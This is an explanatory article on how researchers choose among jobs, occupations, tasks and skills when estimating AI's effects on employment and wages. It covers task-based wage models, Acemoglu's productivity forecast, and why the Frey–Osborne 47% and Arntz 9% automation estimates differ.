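# Jobs, tasks or skills: choosing the unit of analysis for AI's effects on work

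## What jobs, occupations, tasks and skills are

Researchers who study artificial intelligence and employment try to find out which kinds of work AI can do, how employers respond, and what then happens to pay and the number of jobs. They must choose a unit of analysis, the thing they count or score. Some score whole occupations, such as accounting or nursing. Others score the tasks that accountants and nurses do, look at workers' skills, or follow individual workers over time.

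The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated share of jobs at high risk. According to the literature review in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), researchers who scored whole occupations put the share at 47% in the United States. A later team considered roughly the same technology but looked at the tasks inside occupations, and estimated 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

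The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kristalina Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, put the share of jobs with exposure to AI at roughly 40% worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could speed up an occupation's tasks, or of how much people already use it for them. It is not a probability of job loss. The IMF counted positions in occupations that score high for exposure, so the 40% is neither the share of work that AI can do nor the share of people who will lose their work. Headlines rarely include the word "exposure". In October 2026, the Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) described the IMF chief as alarmed at an "AI threat to jobs". The headline of allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026) also got the number wrong, since the article itself gives 40% for the world, 60% for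 advanced economies and 23% for low-income countries.

### The four units

A job is one position that one worker holds at one employer. An occupation is a category in an official classification that groups jobs with similar work. Public debate uses "job" for both, but US statisticians keep the two apart. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2010 SOC User Guide* (2010), turnpike toll collector is a job that belongs to the occupation Cashiers. If every toll road moved to electronic payment, the toll collectors' positions would disappear, but the official figures would show at most a small dip in Cashiers, a very large occupation whose members mostly work in shops. Conversely, an occupation can shrink for years without a single dismissal if employers stop replacing people who leave.

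Jobs within one occupation also differ more than the shared label suggests. The international classification lists 12 tasks for economists and applies the same 12 to econometricians and labour economists. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) extracted 24,048 distinct tasks from 2,818 real economist vacancies. Some of these may be the same duty worded differently in different adverts, but tasks also vary with seniority and field.

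The standard definitions of the other two units, tasks and skills, come from the MIT economist David Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*. A task is "a unit of work activity that produces output", and skills are a worker's capabilities for carrying out tasks. Autor insists on the difference because skills do not produce anything by themselves. An accountant's knowledge of tax law is a skill, but it produces output only when the accountant prepares a return or advises a client. Workers earn wages by applying their skills to tasks.

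The distinction between skills and tasks matters because a worker's tasks can change while their skills stay the same. Suppose tax software starts to compute what a client owes. The accountant understands tax law as well as before, but no longer does one of the tasks that used this knowledge. Whether the accountant now earns more or less for that knowledge depends on the remaining tasks and how good the accountant is at them. Autor gives the harsher example of a skilled production worker who goes into food service after their plant closes. That worker has new tasks and probably draws on different skills, while the old skills go unused.

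Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that people did. Augmentation means that a technology makes people more productive at a task that they still do. Airline gate agents, another of Autor's examples, have experienced both. Check-in machines dispense boarding passes and assign seats in place of the agents, and computers help the agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly. Neither term describes the effect on the whole job, because technology automated some of the agents' tasks and augmented others.

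### How official lists group jobs and describe tasks

The US classifies occupations using the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*. The SOC has four levels, with 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. At every level, it groups jobs mainly by the work people do, though training sometimes counts. A physician assistant, for example, must have graduated from an accredited programme. Job titles serve only as clues. A "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse" goes under Registered Nurses, and an "Automotive Fuel Injection Servicer" goes under Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics.

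Many people, especially in small firms, do work that belongs to more than one occupation, but each job gets a single code. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, coders choose the occupation that requires the highest level of skill or, if there is no measurable difference in skill, the one that takes up the most time. If coders judge managing to be more skilled than selling, a sales manager who also sells counts as a manager even when selling fills most of the week, and the occupational statistics don't record the selling.

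Statisticians decide how many occupations to list. The Census Bureau uses 570 codes, while the SOC has 867 detailed occupations. Between 2010 and 2018, the Bureau deleted 125 codes and added 155. The share of occupations that AI affects therefore depends on which list the researcher used. New work takes time to appear on any of these lists. An occupation without its own entry goes into an "All Other" category, and statisticians will create an entry only if the government's surveys can detect enough people who do the work. Prompt engineering, one of the new roles Georgieva mentions, emerged after the current edition of the SOC, which dates from 2018.

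To find out what people do at work, researchers turn to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and activities of each occupation. It builds on the SOC but splits some occupations further, giving 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data. O*NET's overview also mentions coverage of "more than 55,000 jobs". That must mean kinds of job, since the economy has millions of jobs, so even specialists use the word loosely. The current release has 18,838 task statements, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*, or about 20 for each occupation with data. Workers in each occupation and occupational experts provide much of the information, and they rate how relevant and important each task is. A task counts as "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. Other tasks are "supplemental".

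The entry for accountants and auditors has 29 tasks. Five of them, in O*NET's wording, are:

- Process invoices for payment.
- Prepare adjusting journal entries.
- Examine inventory to verify journal and ledger entries.
- Confer with company officials about financial and regulatory matters.
- Supervise auditing of establishments, and determine scope of investigation required.

The skills are in a separate list on the same page: reading comprehension, active listening, critical thinking, mathematics, persuasion and ten others. None is specific to accounting, and many would also appear on a list for lawyers. Each task statement, by contrast, belongs to exactly one occupation, so anyone who wants to compare the tasks of accountants and, say, budget analysts has to go up a level, to the 2,000 or so "detailed work activities" under which O*NET groups its tasks.

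The choice of unit can greatly change the measured exposure of accountants. Suppose software can do 12 of the 29 tasks listed for them. A count of tasks shows that AI can do 41% of the list. Counting exposed occupations requires a cut-off. If the cut-off is half the tasks, no accountants are exposed, but if it is a tenth, all of them are. These results all describe the same software, and none of them shows how many accountants firms will want next year.

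The 12 tasks also do not necessarily take up 41% of an accountant's time. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) therefore treats the share of working hours as a separate quantity, which existing exposure measures leave out and which arguably matters more for displacement. The task list may be incomplete too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET.

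The gap between units in the imaginary software example also appears in real data. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, occupations contract faster than the tasks they contain. Adverts measure what employers want to hire, not employment, and the comparison covers only occupations with at least 1,000 postings at both ends of the period. Still, a reader who saw only the occupational series would overestimate how quickly the work itself was disappearing.

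Occupational categories can also mislead by staying the same while the work within them changes. Autor cites survey research on Germany, where workers have reported their main activities since 1979. Between 1979 and 1999, the mix of tasks in the German economy changed mainly because people in the same detailed occupations came to do different tasks, and less because workers moved between occupations.

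### The older model of skilled and unskilled labour

For a long time economists studied technology and wages without using occupations or tasks at all. The workhorse was what Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call the canonical model. It has two kinds of worker, high-skilled and low-skilled, who in practice are usually people with and without a university degree. In its simplest form the economy's output Y is

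Y = [(A_L × L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (A_H × H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L and H are the amounts of low-skilled and high-skilled labour, and A_L and A_H measure how productive technology makes each group. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which captures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If employers pay each group what an extra unit of its labour adds to output, the wage of the high-skilled relative to the low-skilled is

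w_H / w_L = (A_H / A_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (H / L)^(−1/σ)

If σ = 2, for example, doubling the number of graduates relative to everyone else lowers their relative wage by about 29%. If technology doubles graduates' relative productivity, their relative wage rises by about 41%, and if both happen at once the two effects cancel. The model can therefore explain why graduates' pay can hold up while their numbers grow, and Acemoglu and Autor credit the model with notable successes.

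AI can enter these equations only by raising A_L or A_H, that is, by making one of the two groups more productive. The equations cannot represent a program that takes over bookkeeping from a clerk, because they do not include individual tasks. As Autor explains, the model treats what an input *is* and what it *does* in production as the same thing. The role of low-skilled labour therefore never changes. Occupations, which are bundles of tasks, have no meaning in such a model either, because once a worker's skill level is known, knowing what the worker does adds no information.

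This made the model hard to reconcile with changes in wages and employment. In the model, Autor notes, technology that makes either high-skilled or low-skilled workers more productive always raises the real earnings of both, yet the real wages of low-skilled American men fell substantially. Employment also grew in high-skill and low-skill occupations relative to those in between, and a model with only two kinds of worker has no middle group with which to represent this change. To address these problems, Acemoglu and Autor proposed a model in which tasks are the basic unit and workers of different skill levels, or machines, compete to do each one.

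### Three questions inside one forecast

A forecast of what AI will do to employment usually runs three questions together:

1. Which work can AI do?
2. How will employers reorganise jobs around it?
3. How many people will employers hire, and at what pay?

The task is the natural unit for finding out which work AI can do, since one can give a system an invoice to process or an inventory to check and look at the result. But being able to do a task with a machine doesn't mean that anyone will. Autor gives the example of Nissan, which relied heavily on robots to build cars in Japan but used far fewer in India, although the same technology was available in both places. Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese wages, so it was cheaper to hire people in India.

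Lists of tasks contain little information about how employers reorganise jobs, which depends on firms and teams. When the check-in machines arrived, airline managers decided whether to keep the same number of gate agents and have them do more rebooking, merge the position with another, or cut it. The machine-learning paper *Position* (2026) describes a persistent mismatch in which AI acts on tasks and workflows, organisations redesign work at the level of teams and firms, and many widely used measures are made at the level of occupations. Adding up task scores into a risk for the whole occupation can then overpredict displacement in some jobs and miss redesign in others.

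Hiring and pay depend on all of this and much else, including how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper and where displaced workers go. Georgieva's article addresses all three questions. The 40% figure covers work that AI could affect. On how jobs are reorganised, Georgieva writes that the nature of work is already changing and that this will probably speed up. She says it is "still too early to predict the toll" on employment, with no apparent impact on the job market so far. The article also cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employer demand has fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations. The two findings are compatible, because a fall in demand for some occupations in one region can easily be too small to show in a total that covers everyone at work.

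## How the task model links technology to wages and employment

A test can show that software processes invoices correctly, but not what will happen to the pay of the people who process them now. Economists use the task model to link what a technology can do to what workers earn. In the model, a firm makes its output by completing a range of tasks, and it gives each task to the worker or machine that can do it at the lowest cost. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip and camera, assembling the parts, running the back office and getting the finished phone to a shop. Craft workers, low-skilled workers or robots could do the assembly.

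In the model, the cost of having a worker do a task is the worker's wage divided by how much of the task they get done. Someone who earns $30 an hour and assembles ten phones an hour costs $3 a phone. A robot gets the task if it costs $2.80 a phone, but not if it costs $3.20. This rule explains why Nissan chose to use far more robots in Japan than in India. Technology affects workers when it makes a machine cheaper than people at a task that people now do.

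This model contains only tasks, machines and groups of workers with different abilities, not jobs or occupations. It also assumes that tasks are separable, so a firm can assign one to a machine without affecting the others. Newer models that treat jobs as bundles of tasks drop this assumption.

### Routine tasks and the shrinking middle

Acemoglu and colleagues trace the approach to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In that model, output comes from many product lines that either labour or capital can make, and the economy grows as inventions move lines from labour to capital.

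*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argues that computers take over routine tasks, meaning those that people can do by following explicit rules, such as adding up a column of figures or repeating the same weld. Computers complement people in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication, because an analyst who has a computer to do the calculations can analyse more. A dull or frequent task is not necessarily routine in this sense. Cleaning hotel rooms is repetitive, but it counts as non-routine because few people could write down rules for it that a machine could follow.

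*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* found that the task model explained 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations, the kind of change that dominated in Germany. A later study, *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, found that such changes account for a third of the decline in the use of routine tasks in the United States. Among occupations that started out equally routine, those that moved towards other tasks escaped the decline in employment and wages.

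The routine category does not fit current AI well. Systems that learn from examples can draft a letter or summarise a contract, though nobody has written complete rules for either task. The model's mechanism still applies, because a firm compares the cost of the system with the cost of the person however the system works.

Acemoglu and Autor turned the idea into a full model of the labour market. They arranged tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the simplest to the most complex, and divided workers into low-, medium- and high-skilled. The advantage of more skilled workers grows with the complexity of the task, so the market splits the line at two points. Low-skilled workers do the tasks below the first point, high-skilled workers do those above the second, and medium-skilled workers do the rest. At each point, a unit of the task costs the same with either neighbouring group. If one group were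 cheaper, firms would switch to it and the point would move.

Suppose machines then become the cheapest way to do a range of tasks in the middle of the line. Autor places most routine work there, done mainly by people with a high-school education but no four-year degree. The displaced workers crowd into neighbouring tasks that they do less well, which lowers their wages. Their real wage can fall even as total output rises. Employment shrinks in the middle relative to the top and the bottom, which economists call job polarisation. Autor points out that the use of the automated tasks has grown explosively, as in the processing behind a single Google query, but the effect on the earning power of the people who used to do them is ambiguous at best.

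A technology that makes only high-skilled workers more productive can lower medium-skilled workers' wages. This can happen if firms give high-skilled workers some of the tasks that medium-skilled workers did, and it isn't profitable to give medium-skilled workers low-skilled workers' tasks instead. In the older two-skill model, making high-skilled workers more productive could not lower other workers' wages.

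### The labour share and the break-even point

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed the model further from 2018 onwards. In its simplest form, tasks run along a line from N−1 to N, so the line always has length 1. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. If firms spend the same amount on every task, then

labour share = N − I

W = (N − I) × Y / L

The first equation gives the fraction of income that goes to workers, which equals the length of their stretch of the line. In the second, the average wage W equals that fraction multiplied by output per worker, where Y is output and L is the number of workers.

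Let N be 1 and I be 0.40, so that workers receive 60% of income. If output per worker is $100,000, the average wage is $60,000. If new software then automates another 3% of all tasks, I rises to 0.43 and the labour share falls to 57%. If output per worker stays at $100,000, the average wage falls to $57,000. The wage rises above $60,000 only if output per worker grows by more than about 5.3%, to over about $105,263.

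The drop from $60,000 to $57,000 is the displacement effect. People have fewer tasks to do, so demand for their labour falls. The rise in output per worker is the productivity effect. Cheaper production raises output, which increases demand for labour in the tasks people still do.

Whether the productivity effect reaches 5.3% depends partly on how quickly firms can add capital. Suppose the software does the 3% of tasks at a 30% lower cost, which saves roughly 1% of total costs. If the economy's stock of capital is fixed, output per worker rises by less than 1% and wages fall by more than 4%. If firms can buy as much capital as they like at a constant price, they invest heavily, output per worker rises by about 7%, and wages rise by a little under 2%.

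Two papers with a common author appear to disagree about wages because they make different assumptions about capital. In *A task-based approach to inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) take the capital stock as given and conclude that automation may reduce wages overall. Acemoglu and colleagues assume unlimited capital at a constant price, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, and find that automation always raises the average wage. The fixed-capital case is probably the better guide to the first years of a fast-moving technology, and the constant-price case to the long run.

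The size of the cost saving matters in both versions. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces still displaces that person fully, but it barely raises productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation and argue that it threatens workers more than brilliant automation does. A self-checkout till that saves a shop very little may be an example. A system that does the same task at a hundredth of the cost would also displace people, but it would make everything that depends on the task much cheaper.

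### New tasks

If automation were the only force, the labour share would fall steadily towards zero. In the formula, new tasks raise N. Because the line keeps its length of 1, the oldest tasks drop out as new ones come in. Suppose N rises from 1 to 1.03 after the software arrives. People now do the tasks from 0.43 to 1.03, and the labour share is back at 0.60. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

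People usually do new tasks before machines do. Advances in radiography, for example, made radiology a large occupation, and smartphones and satellite positioning led to new delivery jobs. Autor argues that people get new tasks first because they can improvise when something unexpected happens, while someone has to formalise a task before a machine can do it. The historical record cannot settle whether this will still hold when machines can improvise too, so the model has to assume an answer.

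The best-known evidence on new work comes from David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who used US census records. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises their finding as being that most current employment is in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that innovations which augment labour create substantial new work. The researchers identified these occupations by looking for new job titles within census categories, so an old, broad category can contain a great deal of new work. Acemoglu and colleagues add that employment also grew in occupations that gained new tasks.

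New tasks have not always kept pace with automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate from industry data that displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War. From the 1980s, displacement was rapid, reinstatement offset little of it, and the labour share fell. Their earlier paper, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

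### Ripple effects, and why augmentation can lower pay

The formula with N and I has only one kind of worker. With several groups, the model can show who loses. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the following rule for a world where no group can take over another's tasks:

change in a group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost)

λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily firms use more of one task when it becomes cheaper relative to the others. The value used here, 0.5, comes from an estimate for Danish manufacturing. With that value, if automation takes over 10% of the tasks done by a group of workers while output grows by 4%, the group's wage falls by about 12%. The wage of a group that loses no tasks rises by about 8%.

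In practice, assemblers who lose their work to robots apply for jobs in warehouses or kitchens, and their competition lowers pay there as well. These ripple effects shift part of the harm from the group that automation hits first to groups whose own tasks have not been automated. Automation of middle-paid work can therefore lower wages at the bottom. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a group bears about 45% of a shock to the demand for its labour and that other groups bear the rest. They also estimate that automation between 1980 and 2016 lowered the wages of American high-school graduates by 4.3%, and that the fall would have been 10.1% if these workers had been unable to compete for other groups' tasks.

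A group's real wage falls only if automation is concentrated on that group, its members have few other tasks to turn to, and the cost saving is small. If automation were spread evenly over all groups, everyone's wage would rise in this version of the model, because the average wage rises.

Augmentation can lower a worker's wage even though the worker keeps the task. Suppose a better drill makes carpenters 10% more productive. There is then more carpentry to sell, so its price falls, by about 17% if λ is 0.5. Each carpenter sells 10% more at that lower price, so the wage drops by about 9%, before counting any benefit from growth in the wider economy. Most of the gain goes to people who do other tasks, because their work is now relatively scarce. The wage rises instead if demand is elastic enough that buyers respond to the lower price with a more than proportional increase in purchases.

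Acemoglu and colleagues compare technologies that each raise the economy's total factor productivity, its efficiency in turning labour and capital into output, by 1%. If a technology makes high-school dropouts more productive only at the tasks they already do, their wages fall by about 2% and everyone else's rise by 2–3%. If it makes them more productive at every task, their wages rise by about 2%, because they can also take over tasks from other groups. If it automates their tasks, their wages fall by about 22%.

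The authors therefore advise against using "augmenting" as shorthand for "good for workers". A software assistant that helps translators translate faster is like the drill. Whether translators' pay rises depends on how much more translation people buy and on whether the assistant lets translators take on tasks they could not do before. In this model, new tasks always raise the wages of the group that gets them, because they spread its labour over more kinds of work.

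### Evidence from 500 groups of American workers

To test the model, Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They compared how hourly wages and hours worked changed across these groups between 1980 and 2016.

No one directly records how many tasks a group of workers has lost, so the researchers estimated it from the fall in each industry's labour share, counting only the part predicted by robots, specialised machinery and specialised software. They divided that loss among groups according to how much of the industry's routine work each did in 1980. To measure new tasks, they used new job titles in official lists from 1977, 1991 and 2000. By these measures, the average worker's group lost 19% of its tasks to automation and gained 22% in new ones. Workers without a college degree lost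 20–30%, and more educated workers gained most of the new tasks.

A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation had 12% lower wages relative to other groups and worked 8.2% fewer hours per person. A 10% gain in new tasks was associated with 8.5% higher relative wages and 26% more hours. Together, task losses and new tasks explain 67–84% of the differences in wage growth between groups and 53–68% of the differences in hours growth. Proxies for the older kind of skill-biased technology, which raises a whole group's productivity, explain no more than a few percentage points of the wage differences.

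The wage results are more robust than the hours results. With controls for education and gender, the wage effects stay at least as large. The 26% gain in hours from new tasks falls to about 6–9% in most versions, with margins of error that include zero. The measure of new tasks is also crude. It gives every new job title the same weight and counts it as new work even if it only renames old work. The average gain of 22% is also in tension with Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier finding of little reinstatement since the 1980s, which they inferred from labour shares rather than job titles.

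This study measures outcomes for groups of workers rather than for occupations. A machinist who changes occupation disappears from the wage statistics for machinists, but still counts towards the average for people of the same age, education and background. That makes the group a better unit for finding out who lost. The study uses occupations only to define routine jobs, as the third of occupations with the most routine content, and to count new titles by occupation. It compares, for example, native-born men who were aged 26–35 and had a high-school education in 1980 with different men of the same description a generation later, so it does not follow individuals either.

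*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) applies the model to occupations. The productivity effect raises demand for all occupations equally, while displacement varies between them. This assumes that the list of occupations stays fixed, which rules out one of the main ways work changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo used local labour markets in a study of industrial robots. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

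Comparisons between groups cannot show whether automation raised or lowered wages overall, because a gain that everyone shares cancels out. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used the full model, with ripple effects, to estimate both the differences between groups and the average effect.

| Cause, 1980–2016 | Share of differences in wage growth explained | Effect on average wage |
|---|---|---|
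| Automation | 55.3% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 8.7% | +7.1% |
| Productivity growth in particular industries | 7.5% | +15.4% |
| Higher price markups | 0.7% | −3.9% |
| Total | 72.2% | +23.0% |

Automation greatly changed the distribution of wages but had little effect on the average. The total in the last column is a reason for caution, however, because real wages grew by only about 5% after adjusting for changes in the workforce. The model also relies on an assumed cost saving of 30% for both automation and new tasks. The figure for automation comes from industrial robots, and the researchers used the same figure for new tasks because they had no direct estimate.

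Acemoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of educated Americans grew greatly after 1980, which should have narrowed the pay gap between them and everyone else. The gap widened instead, so demand for educated workers must have risen much more than wages alone suggest. Automation explains about 14.5% of that larger shift in demand, and the model leaves close to 82% unexplained.

The model's other problem is that it underestimates how much employment falls when demand for labour falls. The basic version holds the number of hours that people want to work constant, so a fall in demand lowers only their pay. If people work less when pay falls, lower demand reduces both wages and hours. With standard estimates of how strongly people respond to pay, a 1% fall in demand should reduce hours by at most 0.5%, but the data imply about 1.4%. The assumption of a competitive labour market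 may be at fault, since firms that pay above the market rate may cut jobs instead of wages. Until someone fixes this, the model is a better guide to relative wages than to the number of people in work.

### A growth forecast from the same model

The task model can also turn estimates about tasks into a forecast for a whole economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, did this for AI in a paper that first circulated in April 2024. The forecast relies on a result called Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in total factor productivity is roughly the share of tasks that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them. *AI Economics* (2026), a post that compares two teams' use of the formula, splits it into four factors:

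TFP gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × productivity gain per task

Acemoglu's inputs were roughly these:

- AI could affect tasks that account for 19.9% of wages.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- Labour makes up about 53.5% of the costs.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on each task.

Their product is 0.66%, the upper estimate for ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu thought even this could be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. AI would probably save less on hard tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. The April 2024 draft put the figure at 0.71% before adjusting for hard tasks and below 0.55% after.

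The 0.71% gain is easy to misread as an annual figure. Tyler Cowen stressed in a blog post on the draft, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that it was the total for the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Cowen would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

The arithmetic is simple, so disputes about the result are mostly about the inputs. If firms found it worth using AI for every affected task instead of 23% of them, the same formula would give about 2.9%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not of language models. The 27% averages two early experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer-support agents, on systems available by early 2023. Anyone who thinks that later systems affect more tasks, or save more on each, can use the same method with higher inputs, as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did in 2024. Their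 median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* instead criticizes the paper for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while excluding the most important channels, chiefly research. The critique argues that productivity growth could double if AI allowed more scientific fields to make progress by spending on computing. Changing the four inputs cannot represent this, because they measure savings on tasks that people already do, while faster invention would raise productivity even in tasks that AI never touches.

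## Why estimates of automatable jobs ranged from 9% to 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put the US figure at 9%. Both estimates are now dated because they depend on what experts expected of technology in the early 2010s. Comparing them is still useful because both relied on the same expert judgements, so the fivefold gap must come from the method.

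### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne drew on a workshop at the University of Oxford's engineering department. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they were most confident about.

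To extend the labels to other occupations, they used a theory about what computers would find hard. Unlike the routine-task model, theirs allowed machines to do almost anything except three kinds of work. These were handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. Nine O*NET ratings stood in for these three obstacles, among them manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical classifier compared the ratings of the 70 occupations with their labels. For each of 702 occupations, it then estimated the probability that the right label was 1:

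probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The classifier computes f from the nine ratings. An occupation with f = 0 gets a probability of 50%, and an occupation needs an f of about 0.85 to reach 70%.

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 70% and low risk if it was below 30%. In 2010, high-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, or about 65 million of 138 million, while the middle group employed 19% and the low-risk group 33%. Most workers in transport, office support and factory production were in the high-risk group, along with cashiers and telemarketers. They expected machines to be able to do this work within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

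The 70% cut-off applies to the probability that a whole occupation is automatable, not to the share of its tasks that a machine can do. The method gave retail salespeople a probability of 92%, which does not mean that software could do 92% of their work. The cut-off also means that an occupation at 71% adds all its workers to the total, while one at 69% adds none.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne fitted it to half of the labelled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but not that they were correct. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that one can judge whether an occupation is automatable only after someone has automated it.

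*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, adds that choosing occupations on which everyone agrees does not remove bias if everyone errs in the same direction. It also reports that the classifier gave restaurant servers a 94% chance of automation, although Frey and Osborne had labelled them as not automatable. They wanted the classifier to correct mistaken labels, so a disagreement is not a malfunction, but these were the labels in which they had the most confidence.

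"The Future of Employment", which produced the 47% figure, did not try to forecast how many jobs would disappear, and it left out wages, the price of machines and regulation. It also said that its method did not capture variation within occupations, such as when a computer takes over some tasks and people spend more time on others. Other researchers nevertheless applied its American scores directly to other countries, which according to Arntz and colleagues produced figures of around 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany. These studies assumed that a German cashier does the same work as an American one, so their estimates could differ between countries only because of the mix of occupations.

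### People in one occupation do different tasks

Arntz and colleagues objected that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations. Many occupations in the high-risk group included work that machines of the time could not do, and people in the same occupation did different amounts of it. The Oxford scores gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% chance of automation and retail salespeople a 92% chance. But in a survey of American workers, only 24% of these clerks and 4% of the salespeople did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

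The same survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, provides some of the best evidence on how much tasks vary within an occupation. Autor and Handel (2009), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, used it because O*NET publishes averages for occupations, which cannot show differences between the people in them. The survey asked workers how long the documents they read were, how often they solved problems that took at least half an hour, how much contact they had with customers, and how much of the day they spent on physical work. Autor and Handel combined the answers into three scales, for work with data, people and things.

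They then measured how much of the variation between workers their occupations explained. Occupation explained 48% of the variation in work with data, 33% in work with people and 54% in work with things. The rest was variation between people in the same occupation.

Some of the variation in reported tasks within an occupation is error. One question asked about "short, repetitive tasks", meaning tasks a machine could do by following rules, but many drivers and service workers apparently took it to mean tedious work. Industrial psychologists tend to treat all variation within an occupation as mistakes of this kind. Autor and Handel tested that view against wages, since random mistakes in the answers should not predict pay. Among people in the same occupation, those who did one standard deviation more work with data earned about 8% more, and those who did one standard deviation more work with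 things earned about 13% less.

The survey covered only 928 workers in 91 occupations. In a sample that small, sorting workers by occupation would appear to explain about a tenth of the variation even if occupation made no difference. The survey is therefore too small to show exactly how much of the variation is due to occupation, but the wage results make it hard to dismiss the differences between workers as noise.

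Tasks within an occupation also change over time. In *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, Spitz-Oener (2006) used surveys to show that most of the change in German work between 1979 and 1999 happened within occupations. Occupations came to require more complex skills, especially where computers spread fastest. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that changes within occupations also dominated in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Scores that treat an occupation as fixed do not account for these changes. An occupation with an automation score of 98% can survive if, for example, software takes over a clerk's ledger entries and the clerk spends the time on customers' queries.

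### How the figure fell to 9% and 14%

To take these differences into account, Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults in many countries what they do at work. They kept the Oxford scores but attached them to individual American workers. The survey data gave only broad occupational groups, so one worker could belong to any of several occupations with different scores. The researchers dealt with this in steps:

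1. They entered each worker several times, once for every score that the worker might have.
2. They estimated how the scores varied with tasks and with other characteristics, such as education, income and firm size.
3. They gave more weight to the scores that best matched each worker's predicted score.
4. They repeated the estimate with the new weights until the weights stopped changing.

The model predicted each worker's final score from their own tasks and characteristics. Among American workers, 9% scored at least 70%. The average for 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with countries ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Differences in the mix of occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States. People in the same occupations did different tasks in different countries, but studies that applied American scores to other countries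 had assumed that the tasks were the same.

Arntz and colleagues call their approach task-based, but they scored jobs, using tasks to describe them, and did not judge whether a machine could do any particular task. Their comparison with the 47% also made two changes at once, moving from occupations to individual jobs and replacing the original scores with predictions from a statistical model. Such predictions are usually less extreme than the data behind them, because the model gives similar workers similar scores. The original scores bunched near 0% and 100%, while most of the predictions were in between. Moving scores towards the middle reduces the number of people who score 70% or more, whatever the unit of analysis.

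*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), a later paper by the same team, found that, with other things equal, accounting for the different tasks within occupations cut the American figure from 38% to 9%. By this reckoning, about 29 points of the original 38-point gap between 47% and 9% came from the unit of analysis, and the other nine from other differences between the studies.

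Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, reused the experts' original judgements of the 70 occupations. They used Canadian survey data, which had much more detailed occupational codes, to estimate how the same three obstacles related to those judgements, then applied that relationship to individual workers in 32 countries. They put 14% of jobs at high risk across these countries, and 10% in the United States.

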